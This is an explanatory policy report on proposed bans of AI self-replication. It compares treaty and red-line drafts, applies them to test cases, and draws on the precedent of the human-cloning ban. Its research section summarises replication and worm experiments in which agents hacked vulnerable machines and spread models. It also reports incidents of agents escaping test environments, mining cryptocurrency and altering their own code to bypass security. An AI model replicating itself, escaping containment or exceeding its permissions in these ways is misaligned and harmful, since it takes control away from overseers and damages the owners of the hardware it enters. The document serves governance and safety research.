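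Under a cloning law, a court can punish the person who transfers the embryo, but it can't fine or imprison an AI system. A rule that AI systems must not copy themselves therefore has to make a person responsible for the copy. That could be the developer, the operator who set the system to work or the owner of the hardware, and perhaps none of them wanted the system to copy itself. A ban on the capability avoids this difficulty because it applies to the people who develop and deploy the system.

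### Banning a class of systems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that believes superintelligent AI would lead to everyone's death, has published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Article I would forbid states to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence" and require them to stop anyone else in their jurisdiction from doing so.

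The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that, so the draft limits computing power, which inspectors can measure. States would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). They would also ban further training of an existing model beyond 10^23 operations, and would report any run above 10^22 to a new international agency before it began. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. MIRI describes these limits as best guesses.

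The limit on chips makes the training limits easier to enforce, but it helps less with the limit on retraining an existing model. Sixteen H100 chips running continuously at their rated speed would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, but only 73 days to perform 10^23. It would therefore be hard to train a large new model on an unmonitored cluster, but someone could exceed the retraining limit within a few months.

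Neither Article I nor the training limits restricts copying as such. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and copying a file does not change them. If a model was legal to train, its owner could make any number of copies without violating Article I, and so could the model itself. The limit on clusters would restrict only where large numbers of copies could run.

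A ban on systems capable of replication also prohibits a class of systems, defined by a single skill. Article I defines its class by overall ability, so it would cover a superintelligence that never tried to copy itself, but not an otherwise unimpressive program that was very good at spreading.

### Replication and recursive self-improvement

The IDAIS statement and the Global Call's example each put copying and improvement in one sentence, but copying only adds more systems, while recursive self-improvement can make a single system more capable. An agent that can reach its own weights and has found suitable hardware may be able to copy itself in little more time than it takes to transfer a large file. Training a better model usually takes far more computing power. Replication is also easier to define, because another working system either exists or does not, whereas improvement is a matter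 of degree.

In December 2025, 76 experts discussed possible red lines at a closed session in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that they grouped self-replication with deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, and grouped recursive self-improvement with the automation of AI research. One proposal was to ban models from updating their own weights while in use. Another was to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them and to large financial or cloud computing services, which would also make it harder for them to copy themselves. Participants pointed out that AI systems were already helping to train and improve others, so any limit on self-improvement would be open to dispute.

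The most important distinction for a ban is whether a person has approved what the system does. People who worry about replication mostly fear copies that no responsible person approved, but companies deliberately use AI to improve AI. Digital Journal's *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude leads more than a quarter of the company's research and development work and collaborates with staff on more than 90% of tasks. A rule against improvement without human approval would let this continue as long as someone at the company approved it.

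Self-replication and training successors can still reinforce each other. Many copies of a capable model could do more research than one, and the successor they trained might be better at making unapproved copies. Banning one process would therefore reduce the risk from the other, but would not replace a ban on both.

### Where the proposals stand

At the UN General Assembly, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). By early December 2026, governments had announced no such agreement. The campaign had also suggested a more modest goal for the end of the year, a UN resolution or a ministerial statement inviting states to negotiate.

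The more than 300 prominent people who have signed the Global Call do not necessarily all support a ban on replication. The campaign gives that example only in its answers to frequently asked questions, where it says that it does not focus on endorsing particular red lines. It also says there that the UN's 2005 declaration on cloning "established a crucial global norm", which overstates the standing of a non-binding text that fewer than half of the UN's members voted for.

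The President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. Its 22 initial signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China. They asked for mandatory testing of models before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not specify the thresholds, so the ability to self-replicate could become one of them.

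Three days later, AI Safety Connect issued a statement with the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which both also run the Global Call. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) welcomed the leaders' call, which it said had more than 27 signatories by then, and urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and the statement asks governments to turn these into a common threshold that independent experts verify. It does not specify the threshold or explain how to establish that self-improvement has become safe.

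Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, made a similar demand in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026). Citing the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, he asked countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. He also wanted countries to invest in ways of verifying how computer hardware is used, so that the United States and China could make a deal later.

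In Paris in November, six governments and several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, including loss of control.

On 30 November, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI is used for good purposes and kept from bad actors. These are aims for governments to negotiate, and none yet forbids a particular act. Britain's AI Security Institute is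 due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

| Document | Mentions self-replication | Mentions recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement, March 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Global Call, September 2025 | As an example | As an example |
| A Call for Control, September 2026 | No | No |
| AI Safety Connect statement, September 2026 | No | Yes, as something to limit |
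| Manchester Compact proposal, November 2026 | No | Yes, as a danger |

The recent statements have thus moved away from replication, mostly towards recursive self-improvement. A likely reason is that companies now openly report how much of their research is done by AI. Some in the industry also want limits on capabilities in general. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Fauchet supports the idea but asks what exactly the limits would be and who would measure them.

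### Seven test cases

The following table applies the three kinds of rule as literally as possible, assuming that the model is not a superintelligence and was legal to train.

| Case | Act: IDAIS statement | Capability: Global Call's example | Class: MIRI's Article I |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company starts a thousand instances of its model | Allowed | Forbidden if the model could copy itself without approval | Allowed |
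| An agent starts copies of itself in a cloud account that its operator provided | Forbidden unless a person explicitly approves and helps | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| An agent copies its weights to an outside server unasked | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An agent installs a different company's model | Unclear | Forbidden only if the agent could also copy itself | Allowed |
| Researchers let a model try to copy itself in a sealed test | Forbidden if nobody helps it | Forbidden if it is capable | Allowed |
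| A person releases a self-spreading program built on open weights | Allowed if that person's approval counts | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An agent trains a successor | Forbidden unless a person explicitly approves and helps | Forbidden if this counts as significant self-improvement | Allowed below the training limits |

A useful ban has to let a company start a thousand instances of a model, which is ordinary business. Under the capability rule, a model that could copy itself without approval is illegal whether the company runs one instance or a thousand. The Global Call cites a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which experts forecast that AI could replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. If they were right, a capability rule would soon ban the most advanced models. Some supporters may want that, but it would forbid much more than a ban on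 unauthorised copying.

The second case is harder. Suppose an operator gives an agent a cloud account with a budget of $1,000 and asks it to analyse a large set of documents. The agent rents five more machines and starts a copy of itself on each to share the work. The operator may be pleased with the result, but never mentioned copies and so did not explicitly approve them. The World Economic Forum's word "unauthorized" makes it easier to argue that the account and budget were permission enough. IDAIS also requires human assistance, so even an operator who had approved the copies would have had to help make them.

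This case also depends on what counts as a copy of the agent. If the agent only sends requests to a model on a company's servers, the company can still cut off all six programs at once. That is much less worrying than five copies that can run independently, but the wording of the IDAIS statement does not distinguish between the two cases.

The act rule works best when an agent copies its weights to an outside server unasked. A literal reading of Article I does not cover the copy, though the treaty's limits on chips might if the server belonged to a large, undeclared cluster. Drafters would still have to decide when the violation happens. A law that banned only working copies would not apply to a stored file, much as the British bill of 2001 did not clearly cover storing cloned embryos. Forbidding the transfer itself would be safer, because the developer may not be able to delete a file from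 an outside server or find out who else has copied it.

An agent without access to its own weights might still be able to download another company's open-weight model, install it on a rented server, pass on its instructions and notes, and leave it to continue the task. A rule about self-replication would miss this because the agent has not copied itself, just as a rule about identical genes might miss an edited clone. But the result could be as dangerous as a copy, since a capable agent would be running on a machine that nobody was watching. The IDAIS phrase about "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities" might cover it, if assembling a system from an existing model counts as creating a new one.

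The IDAIS requirement of human assistance causes the most trouble in sealed tests, where researchers approve a model's attempt to copy itself but don't help, because they want to find out whether it can do so alone. On a literal reading, they break the rule. That can hardly be the intent, since the same statement calls for "rigorous empirical evaluations". The capability rule creates a worse problem because it discourages testing. If the model succeeds, the developer has proved that it built an illegal system, so it would do better not to test, or to run a weak test that the model is likely to fail. MIRI's draft allows its international agency to make exceptions for safety evaluations by a two-thirds council vote.

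Tests also have to keep the copies contained. The Call for Control refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Researchers' approval of a test should therefore cover only the copies inside the test environment. Any copy outside it is unapproved, even if the researchers asked the model to replicate.

The act rule fails badly when a person deliberately releases a self-spreading program. The person combines an open-weight model with code that breaks into other people's machines and installs both the model and the code there. The IDAIS statement allows this if anyone's approval is enough, because the person explicitly approved the copying and helped start it. The capability rule does better, because the person has deployed a system that makes further copies without anyone authorising them. But it could also apply to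 the company that published the weights, even though the model may have been unable to spread until somebody added the code.

MIRI's draft has the strictest rule about an agent that trains a successor. A training run counts towards its limits whether a person or an AI starts it, and a company cannot exempt its own run by approving it. The IDAIS statement explicitly covers successors but lets people approve them. It is less clear whether the Global Call's example covers them, because a new model is arguably not an improvement of the old one and nobody has defined "significantly".

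But the draft sets its limits by amount of computation, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less of it. Participants in The Future Society's session warned that such limits would have to change as training became more efficient. The draft lets the agency's director change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the council must confirm the change within thirty days.

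### What approval must mean

The self-spreading program shows why it matters who approves a copy. If anyone could, an attacker could authorise copies on a stranger's computer. Approval should come from someone responsible for the AI system, and whoever controls the destination hardware should also agree. The attacker could then not authorise those copies, and an AI company's employee could not authorise copies on a customer's machines without the customer's agreement.

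Approval also has to be specific enough to distinguish planned copies from unplanned ones, but engineers need not approve each copy separately. They could approve up to 50 instances in a named data centre for a month and let software start them as demand rises. A 51st instance, or one started elsewhere, would be unapproved. The copies should not be able to approve further copies, since one approval could otherwise lead to unlimited growth. The approval should also name someone who can shut every copy down.

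Requiring a person's approval doesn't help if that person doesn't understand what they are approving. Participants in the London session expected governments and companies to claim that "superficial human oversight" was enough to satisfy a red line. An employee who clicks "yes" on hundreds of requests a day provides that kind of oversight. They also worried that capable models might persuade or manipulate people into giving them access that a rule denied. The doctors who transferred He Jiankui's edited embryos agreed to a transfer on the basis of false information. If an AI system deceives the person who approves a copy, that approval should not count either.

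Of the existing proposals, the IDAIS statement handles the seven cases best, mainly because it covers more than exact copies. It still needs to define approval more strictly, drop the requirement of assistance, cover other companies' models, and name the people it binds. With those changes, it would allow a company's thousand instances and a properly sealed test, but forbid the self-spreading program and the unrequested transfer of weights. Agents could start copies in an operator's account only within limits the operator had agreed to.

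The revised rule would still let companies use AI to train more capable successors, provided that the right person approved. Governments that want to limit recursive self-improvement need a separate rule for that, such as a limit on training. The word "similar" would also require some agreed measure of ability, or an agent could avoid the rule by installing a slightly weaker model. For replication itself, the rule could read as follows:

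No one may operate or release an AI system in a way that lets it transfer its weights to other hardware, or set up another AI system of similar or greater ability, unless a person responsible for the system and whoever controls the hardware have knowingly agreed to it in advance. Their agreement must cover where the weights or new systems will be, how many there may be, and who can shut them down. The rule applies whether the new system is a copy, a different model or a successor.

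## What AI systems have done in replication tests

In several tests during 2026, AI agents installed working models on other machines without human help. The researchers had told the agents to do this and made the machines easy to enter. No AI system is known to have replicated on its own initiative or spread outside a test.

### Testing one step at a time

Early tests divided replication into steps and tested each one, without requiring an agent to make a complete copy of itself. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues gave four simple agents twelve tasks related to autonomous replication and adaptation, and the agents completed only the easiest. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers continued to test the steps separately.

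The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this approach in RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, setting up a replica on new hardware, and keeping it running for a long time. They tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the steps and were improving rapidly.

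According to AISI's summary of the results for seven models, the models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's interface, but struggled to set up replicas on that hardware and keep their access to it. One test measured whether an agent could deploy copies of itself across a network, and whether a copy could then do the same.

AISI does not claim that a model able to do every step could carry out the whole sequence. If an agent succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time and gets only one try, it will complete all ten about 35% of the time.

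### Whole copies

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Each agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine, install a model there with a copy of the agent's own program and instructions, and start it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%.

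Neither of these models copied itself. They could not reach their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen, an open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. One with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) succeeded in 33% of attempts, and an older but larger one in 6% to 19%. A ban on exact copies would cover the Qwen results but not the 81% result.

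Progress had been fast. Claude Opus 4 had managed only 6% and GPT-5 had never succeeded. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought this rise within 12 months was the "genuinely new" part of the study.

### Copies that make further copies

Air and colleagues point out that a new copy can repeat the process on another machine. Two later studies let such chains run longer. Both used a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another.

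*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The researchers started one agent, left it alone for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Copies made further copies for up to seven generations.

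Individual attempts often failed. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports success rates of about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for using it and 88% for installing the copy, where the agent had ready-made tools. Multiplying these rates gives about 37% for a full attack. The worm still reached 62% of the network, because copies could retry machines where earlier attempts had failed. Success rates from single attempts may therefore understate what a group of copies can do if nobody interrupts them.

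Many of the copies were incomplete, however. A machine without a suitable chip could not run the model, so the agent program there sent its requests to a captured machine that could. Each run began partway through an imagined outbreak, with the model already running on machines outside the network that represented earlier victims. None of the copies used an account with an AI company, so closing one would not have stopped them. But the incomplete copies would have stopped working if defenders had found and shut down every machine that ran the model.

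Anthropic published the other study on 12 October 2026. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could complete the whole cycle in a simplified test. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researchers made eight cloud computers behave like Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and no other open-weight model in the test completed every step.

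量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news article, adds that GLM-5.2 reached seven machines in the remaining trial. It also reports that GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. As in Palisade's best result, the AI spread a different model instead of copying itself.

The researchers had also removed the hardest part of a real attack by using machines that required no login. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they call the result an upper bound for this reason, and quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

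| Test | Model that did the work | Model it installed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% of attempts |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% of attempts |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Itself | 33% of attempts |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Itself | 6% to 19% of attempts |
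| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | An open-weight model from 2025 | Itself, on machines able to run it | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

### Small models on cheap devices

GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a household device. Anthropic was mainly concerned about models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, which might run on poorly secured televisions and ovens that no AI company controls.

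To find out whether such hardware was good enough, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 300-word answer would take about 17 minutes. The test shows that the boxes can run the model, but the researchers set it up themselves, so it doesn't show that a model could install itself on them.

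A single box with 4 GB of memory would have to run a much weaker model. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a home computer with the same amount of memory and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

Other experiments tested whether small models could install models. Zhou and Freeman found that an agent using a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also let each agent leave notes for its successors. According to 量子位, agents set up a model successfully 45% of the time in the first generation and between 61% and 84% of the time in later ones. Help from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 made no difference, because the small model did not ask the right questions.

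The notes complicate Hintze's argument that a model cannot evolve just by copying its file, because later agents did better with the same weights. Passing on notes also takes far less computing power than retraining.

The small models could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that, if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that small models able to spread their own weights may be possible soon after. This forecast is about the simplified test, in which the machines were open to anyone, so even if it is right, a small model would still have to get into real devices.

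But model size may matter less than the forecast implies. In May, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed Palisade's whole sequence in a third of its attempts, though it ran on an expensive data-centre chip. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underrated small models, which reason well enough but lack technical knowledge, so they supplied that knowledge through the software around the model. Better software of this kind could let a small model replicate even if the model itself doesn't improve.

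Replicators on household devices would probably spread slowly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports an estimate that each copy would take a day or more. She compares the possible scale with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them cheap TV boxes. Kimwolf would have had about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $1.25 million at the 2025 price MIRI used in its draft treaty. A network of this size would have much less computing power than an AI company, but nobody could switch it off from one place.

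### Easy targets and missing defenders

Experts outside these projects doubt that the results would carry over to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable but expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned in the same article that the world was quickly nearing the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

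O'Reilly's objection applies to all three studies. Every machine in the Toronto-led worm test had at least one planted weakness, and Guan and colleagues say they did not test whether the agent could find rare targets or evade active monitoring. They also left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect or remove. A criminal would probably add them, so the test was unrealistically hard for the worm in this respect, though much too easy in others.

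Ordinary malware is usually small, but a model's weights take up gigabytes, which would make replicating agents easier to detect. Stanciuc notes that internet providers could spot large files moving between devices that do not normally communicate, and could then quarantine the customers involved. An agent might instead download an open-weight model from a public site onto each device, but a TV box that suddenly downloads several gigabytes may also attract attention. Nobody has yet published a test of replicating agents against defenders who actively look for and remove them.

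Anthropic does not expect defenders to win completely. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes its advice to make it harder for replicators to spread through systems and to prepare for a world "where they are here to stay".

### Replication on instruction

In all three studies, the researchers told the agents to spread. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, made this one of his main criticisms of Anthropic's study. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote, "The experiment was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents and that the machines required no login.

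The models in these tests were told to replicate, so the results are directly relevant to deliberate release, where a criminal would also launch an agent and tell it to spread. The tests give almost no evidence about whether a system would copy itself when its operator wants something else. As The Decoder points out, Palisade tested the models' ability to replicate, not their tendency to do it.

There is a little evidence that agents given a replication task go beyond their instructions. Guan and colleagues did not tell their agent to change its own code, but it did so several times after failed attempts, sometimes to get past a machine's security controls. The agent could not alter the barriers that contained the experiment, because the researchers had put them outside the virtual machines.

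### Incidents outside the tests

No AI system is known to have copied itself to outside machines without approval, but agents have done some related things. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Obtaining resources is the first of the four areas in RepliBench, and this agent did it without being asked.

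In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environments connected, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In a similar incident at OpenAI, a model got online by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

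The Anthropic incident is weak evidence that a model would knowingly attack real systems, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. But the same mistake in a replication test could have put working copies of the models on strangers' computers, even with every model following its instructions.

Criminals do not appear to have such a tool yet. Maor, a security expert quoted in Raconteur's *AI worms*, had not seen criminals use malware that runs and copies itself without supervision, but said they "are trying to get there" while concentrating on easier methods.

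## The argument from cloning to AI, premise by premise

AI agents can already copy models between machines when researchers tell them to, so a ban on unauthorised replication would depend on people choosing not to do something they can do. Several writers on AI cite human cloning to show that people do make such choices. That claim is much easier to support than a prediction that an AI ban would hold.

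### Who has used the comparison

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, December 2022) disputed the common assumption that slowing down a technology would be radical. Grace listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value but that people had pursued much more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, and the cloning and genetic manipulation of humans. She concluded that people make real choices about technology, and that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

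Grace also argued that restraint does not require a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because people don't want to, and hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look strange. Cloning fits this account well because the UN negotiations failed and still no verified human clone appeared. AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, later studied other technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but approached with caution. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers, but not from cloning.

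Matthijs Maas made a similar case a few months before Grace, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, but not human cloning. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because histories give unbuilt technologies little attention and because people easily assume afterwards that those technologies would never have worked.

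But Maas also names three factors that seem to have helped in the past: a long development path with no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He finds all three absent or weaker for AI. Cloning clearly had only public aversion, because companies made money from cloned livestock and pets, and many laboratories worked on the technique.

Other writers use cloning to argue against the claim that advanced AI is inevitable. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf describes how *WIRED* magazine repeatedly presented human cloning as certain to happen in issues from 1997 to 2002. Richard Seed wrote in one of them, "There's no way you can stop science." Karpf says Sam Altman of OpenAI makes the same argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In Karpf's view, calling a technology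 inevitable is a way to avoid explaining why anyone should want it. In Chapter 8 of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) also denies that AGI is inevitable and proposes ways to prevent it.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett contrasts moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, with those that became indefinite bans, such as the ones on cloning and heritable genome editing. He fears that a pause in AI could also become indefinite, and gives a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions will delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He also thinks an indefinite ban on AI would be far harder to maintain than a ban on cloning.

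A precedent can be useful even if the two cases differ a great deal. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. She found that the analogy gave researchers concepts, warned them about approaches that would fail, and made ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires close similarity. Grace and Karpf use cloning in the last of these ways, and one technology that people left alone is enough to show that not everything possible gets built. A prediction about AI replication needs a longer argument:

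1. Many countries forbid human reproductive cloning, and almost all condemn it.
2. Scientists could have cloned a person, and somebody wanted them to.
3. Nobody has done it.
4. The bans are a large part of the reason.
5. AI self-replication is like cloning in the respects that mattered.

If all five are true, a ban on AI self-replication would probably hold too.

### Law, feasibility and demand

The obvious objection to the first premise is that the law has large gaps. Only about 30% of UN members have a known ban, and the United States has no federal statute. The New Atlantis notes that a 2009 bill by Representative Bart Stupak to ban all human cloning had 62 co-sponsors but never reached a vote. Condemnation is much more widespread than legislation, however. Every delegation at the UN negotiations wanted to ban reproductive cloning, and The New Atlantis reports that polls show consistent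 and overwhelming opposition to it. The gaps could make the precedent more attractive, because they suggest that a ban can succeed without covering every country. That helps only if a ban on AI replication could succeed with similar gaps, which depends on the fifth premise.

The second premise was false for many years. Until 2013, nobody could reliably grow a cloned human embryo to the stage that yields stem cells. Yet *WIRED* predicted in February 2001 that someone would clone a human within 12 months, and Karpf quotes Michael Bishop, the president of the biotechnology company Infigen, who thought someone had probably done it already because it was "too bloody easy". Maas's warning about hindsight does not make the premise true for those years, because capable laboratories were trying to grow such embryos and failing.

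Since 2013 the main doubt has been about demand. Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell scientist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, says in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Will ‘common sense’ keep us from making human clones?* that "No one's really suggested any good reason for doing it". If so, avoiding cloning took little restraint, and it tells us little about technologies that people badly want. But a few people did want clones. Mark Hunt paid for a laboratory to clone his dead son, and the forum discussion *Ask LW* says the economist Bryan Caplan has expressed interest in cloning himself, largely because identical twins tend to value their bond. The premise is therefore true for recent years and for a small number of customers. Grace's guess that the technology has substantial economic value is harder to defend for reproductive cloning than for genetic manipulation.

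The third premise is much more certain. Somebody could be hiding a cloned child, but each birth would probably take a dozen or more surrogate mothers, any of whom might talk. One secret clone would hardly weaken the argument, which requires only that cloning be extremely rare.

### Whether the bans made the difference

The fourth premise is the weakest of those about cloning itself, because countries without a ban have no verified clone either. Greely (2020) also pointed out in *‘A real mystery’* that the laws had not changed substantially in two decades, so new laws cannot explain why people stopped announcing attempts once cloned embryos became possible.

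Karpf puts more weight on how laboratories work. In March 1998, *WIRED* published a story about fictional biologists at the University of Pennsylvania who ignored President Clinton's moratorium on federal funding, cloned a child and kept quiet for years. Karpf finds their behaviour wildly unrealistic, because a real team would have had to lie to the board that reviews research on people and falsify its annual reports. Everyone involved would have risked their job, and the junior members would have been unemployable. Private investors would not have replaced the lost public money, because they accept financial risk but avoid basic research that may never lead to a product.

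This partly supports the premise, because funding conditions and ethics review are public rules, though not bans. A statute also gives a university a clear reason to refuse a project. Several kinds of rule plausibly helped to prevent cloning, as did the danger to the child and the lack of demand.

That version creates a problem for the comparison with AI because the restraints Karpf describes are much weaker in AI. Companies pay for most of the leading research and already sell the results, so investors face ordinary financial risk. An engineer who wants to copy a model does not need approval from an ethics board. If funding and career concerns were the main restraints on cloning, a law against AI replication would have much less support from them.

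### How AI replication compares with cloning

The fifth premise covers several comparisons, most of which suggest that a ban on AI replication would be harder to maintain than a ban on cloning.

| | Reproductive cloning | AI self-replication | Effect on an AI ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial and military demand | Small | Large for capable AI, smaller for unauthorised copies | Harder, especially for a ban on a system class |
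| Number of capable actors | Few teams | Anyone who can run a capable open-weight model | Harder |
| Visibility | Pregnancy looks ordinary | Large data centres are conspicuous, single copies are not | Easier for large systems, harder for small ones |
| Skill and equipment | Needed again for every child | Needed mainly for the first working replicator | Harder |
| Public revulsion | Strong | Weak towards AI, stronger towards malicious software | Harder, but less so for a narrow ban |
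| Ability of the forbidden thing to act | None | It can spread, retry and adapt | Much harder |

**Demand.** Panayiotis Zavos's hundred or so cloning enquiries, at up to $75,000 each, would have been worth about $7.5 million. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI with a larger market, the chemicals that governments banned to protect the ozone layer. That market was about $10 billion when governments agreed to the ban, and Scher guesses that the AI industry is roughly 30 times larger. Scher, who works at MIRI and supports a treaty, adds that greater capability makes AI both more useful and more dangerous, so banning dangerous AI also means giving up benefits.

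Banning a class of AI systems is a serious problem if systems already in use fall within it. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligent AI. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the American bill would ban. Legislators who banned cloning never faced this objection, because there were no human clones and nobody's business depended on them. A ban on unauthorised replication would face less resistance than a ban on a class of systems, since companies could still make all the copies they approved. But companies want agents that can rent servers and install software, and an agent needs the same skills to replicate.

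Military demand also differs. Cloned soldiers would take as long to grow up as anyone else, whereas a program that spread through an enemy's network and adapted to its defences could be useful within days. The economic incentives differ too. A country that allowed cloning could expect to attract only a few fertility patients, but Matthew Barnett worries about the advantage to any country that refuses to join a ban on advanced AI. He compares such countries to tax havens, which survive because they attract other countries' capital, and thinks the gains from AI would be much larger.

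Scher replies that superintelligent AI might destroy the country that built it, so a government that understood the danger would have no reason to want it. Grace makes much the same point about companies. If governments and companies believe this argument, a ban on superintelligence could be easier. The argument applies less well to a criminal's self-replicating AI, which could harm strangers without harming the criminal.

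**Capable actors.** Cloning a human takes a skilled embryologist and a clinic, and few teams have ever grown cloned human embryos. Training the best AI models still takes a large company, but downloading a model does not. Some open-weight models have already copied themselves in tests.

The number of people able to train dangerous models is also likely to grow. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If governments made chips eleven times more expensive, this trend alone would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years. Researchers estimated that better image-recognition algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months. At that rate, a fixed limit on computation would allow 16 times as much useful work after three years. Cloning is also becoming easier, but much more slowly.

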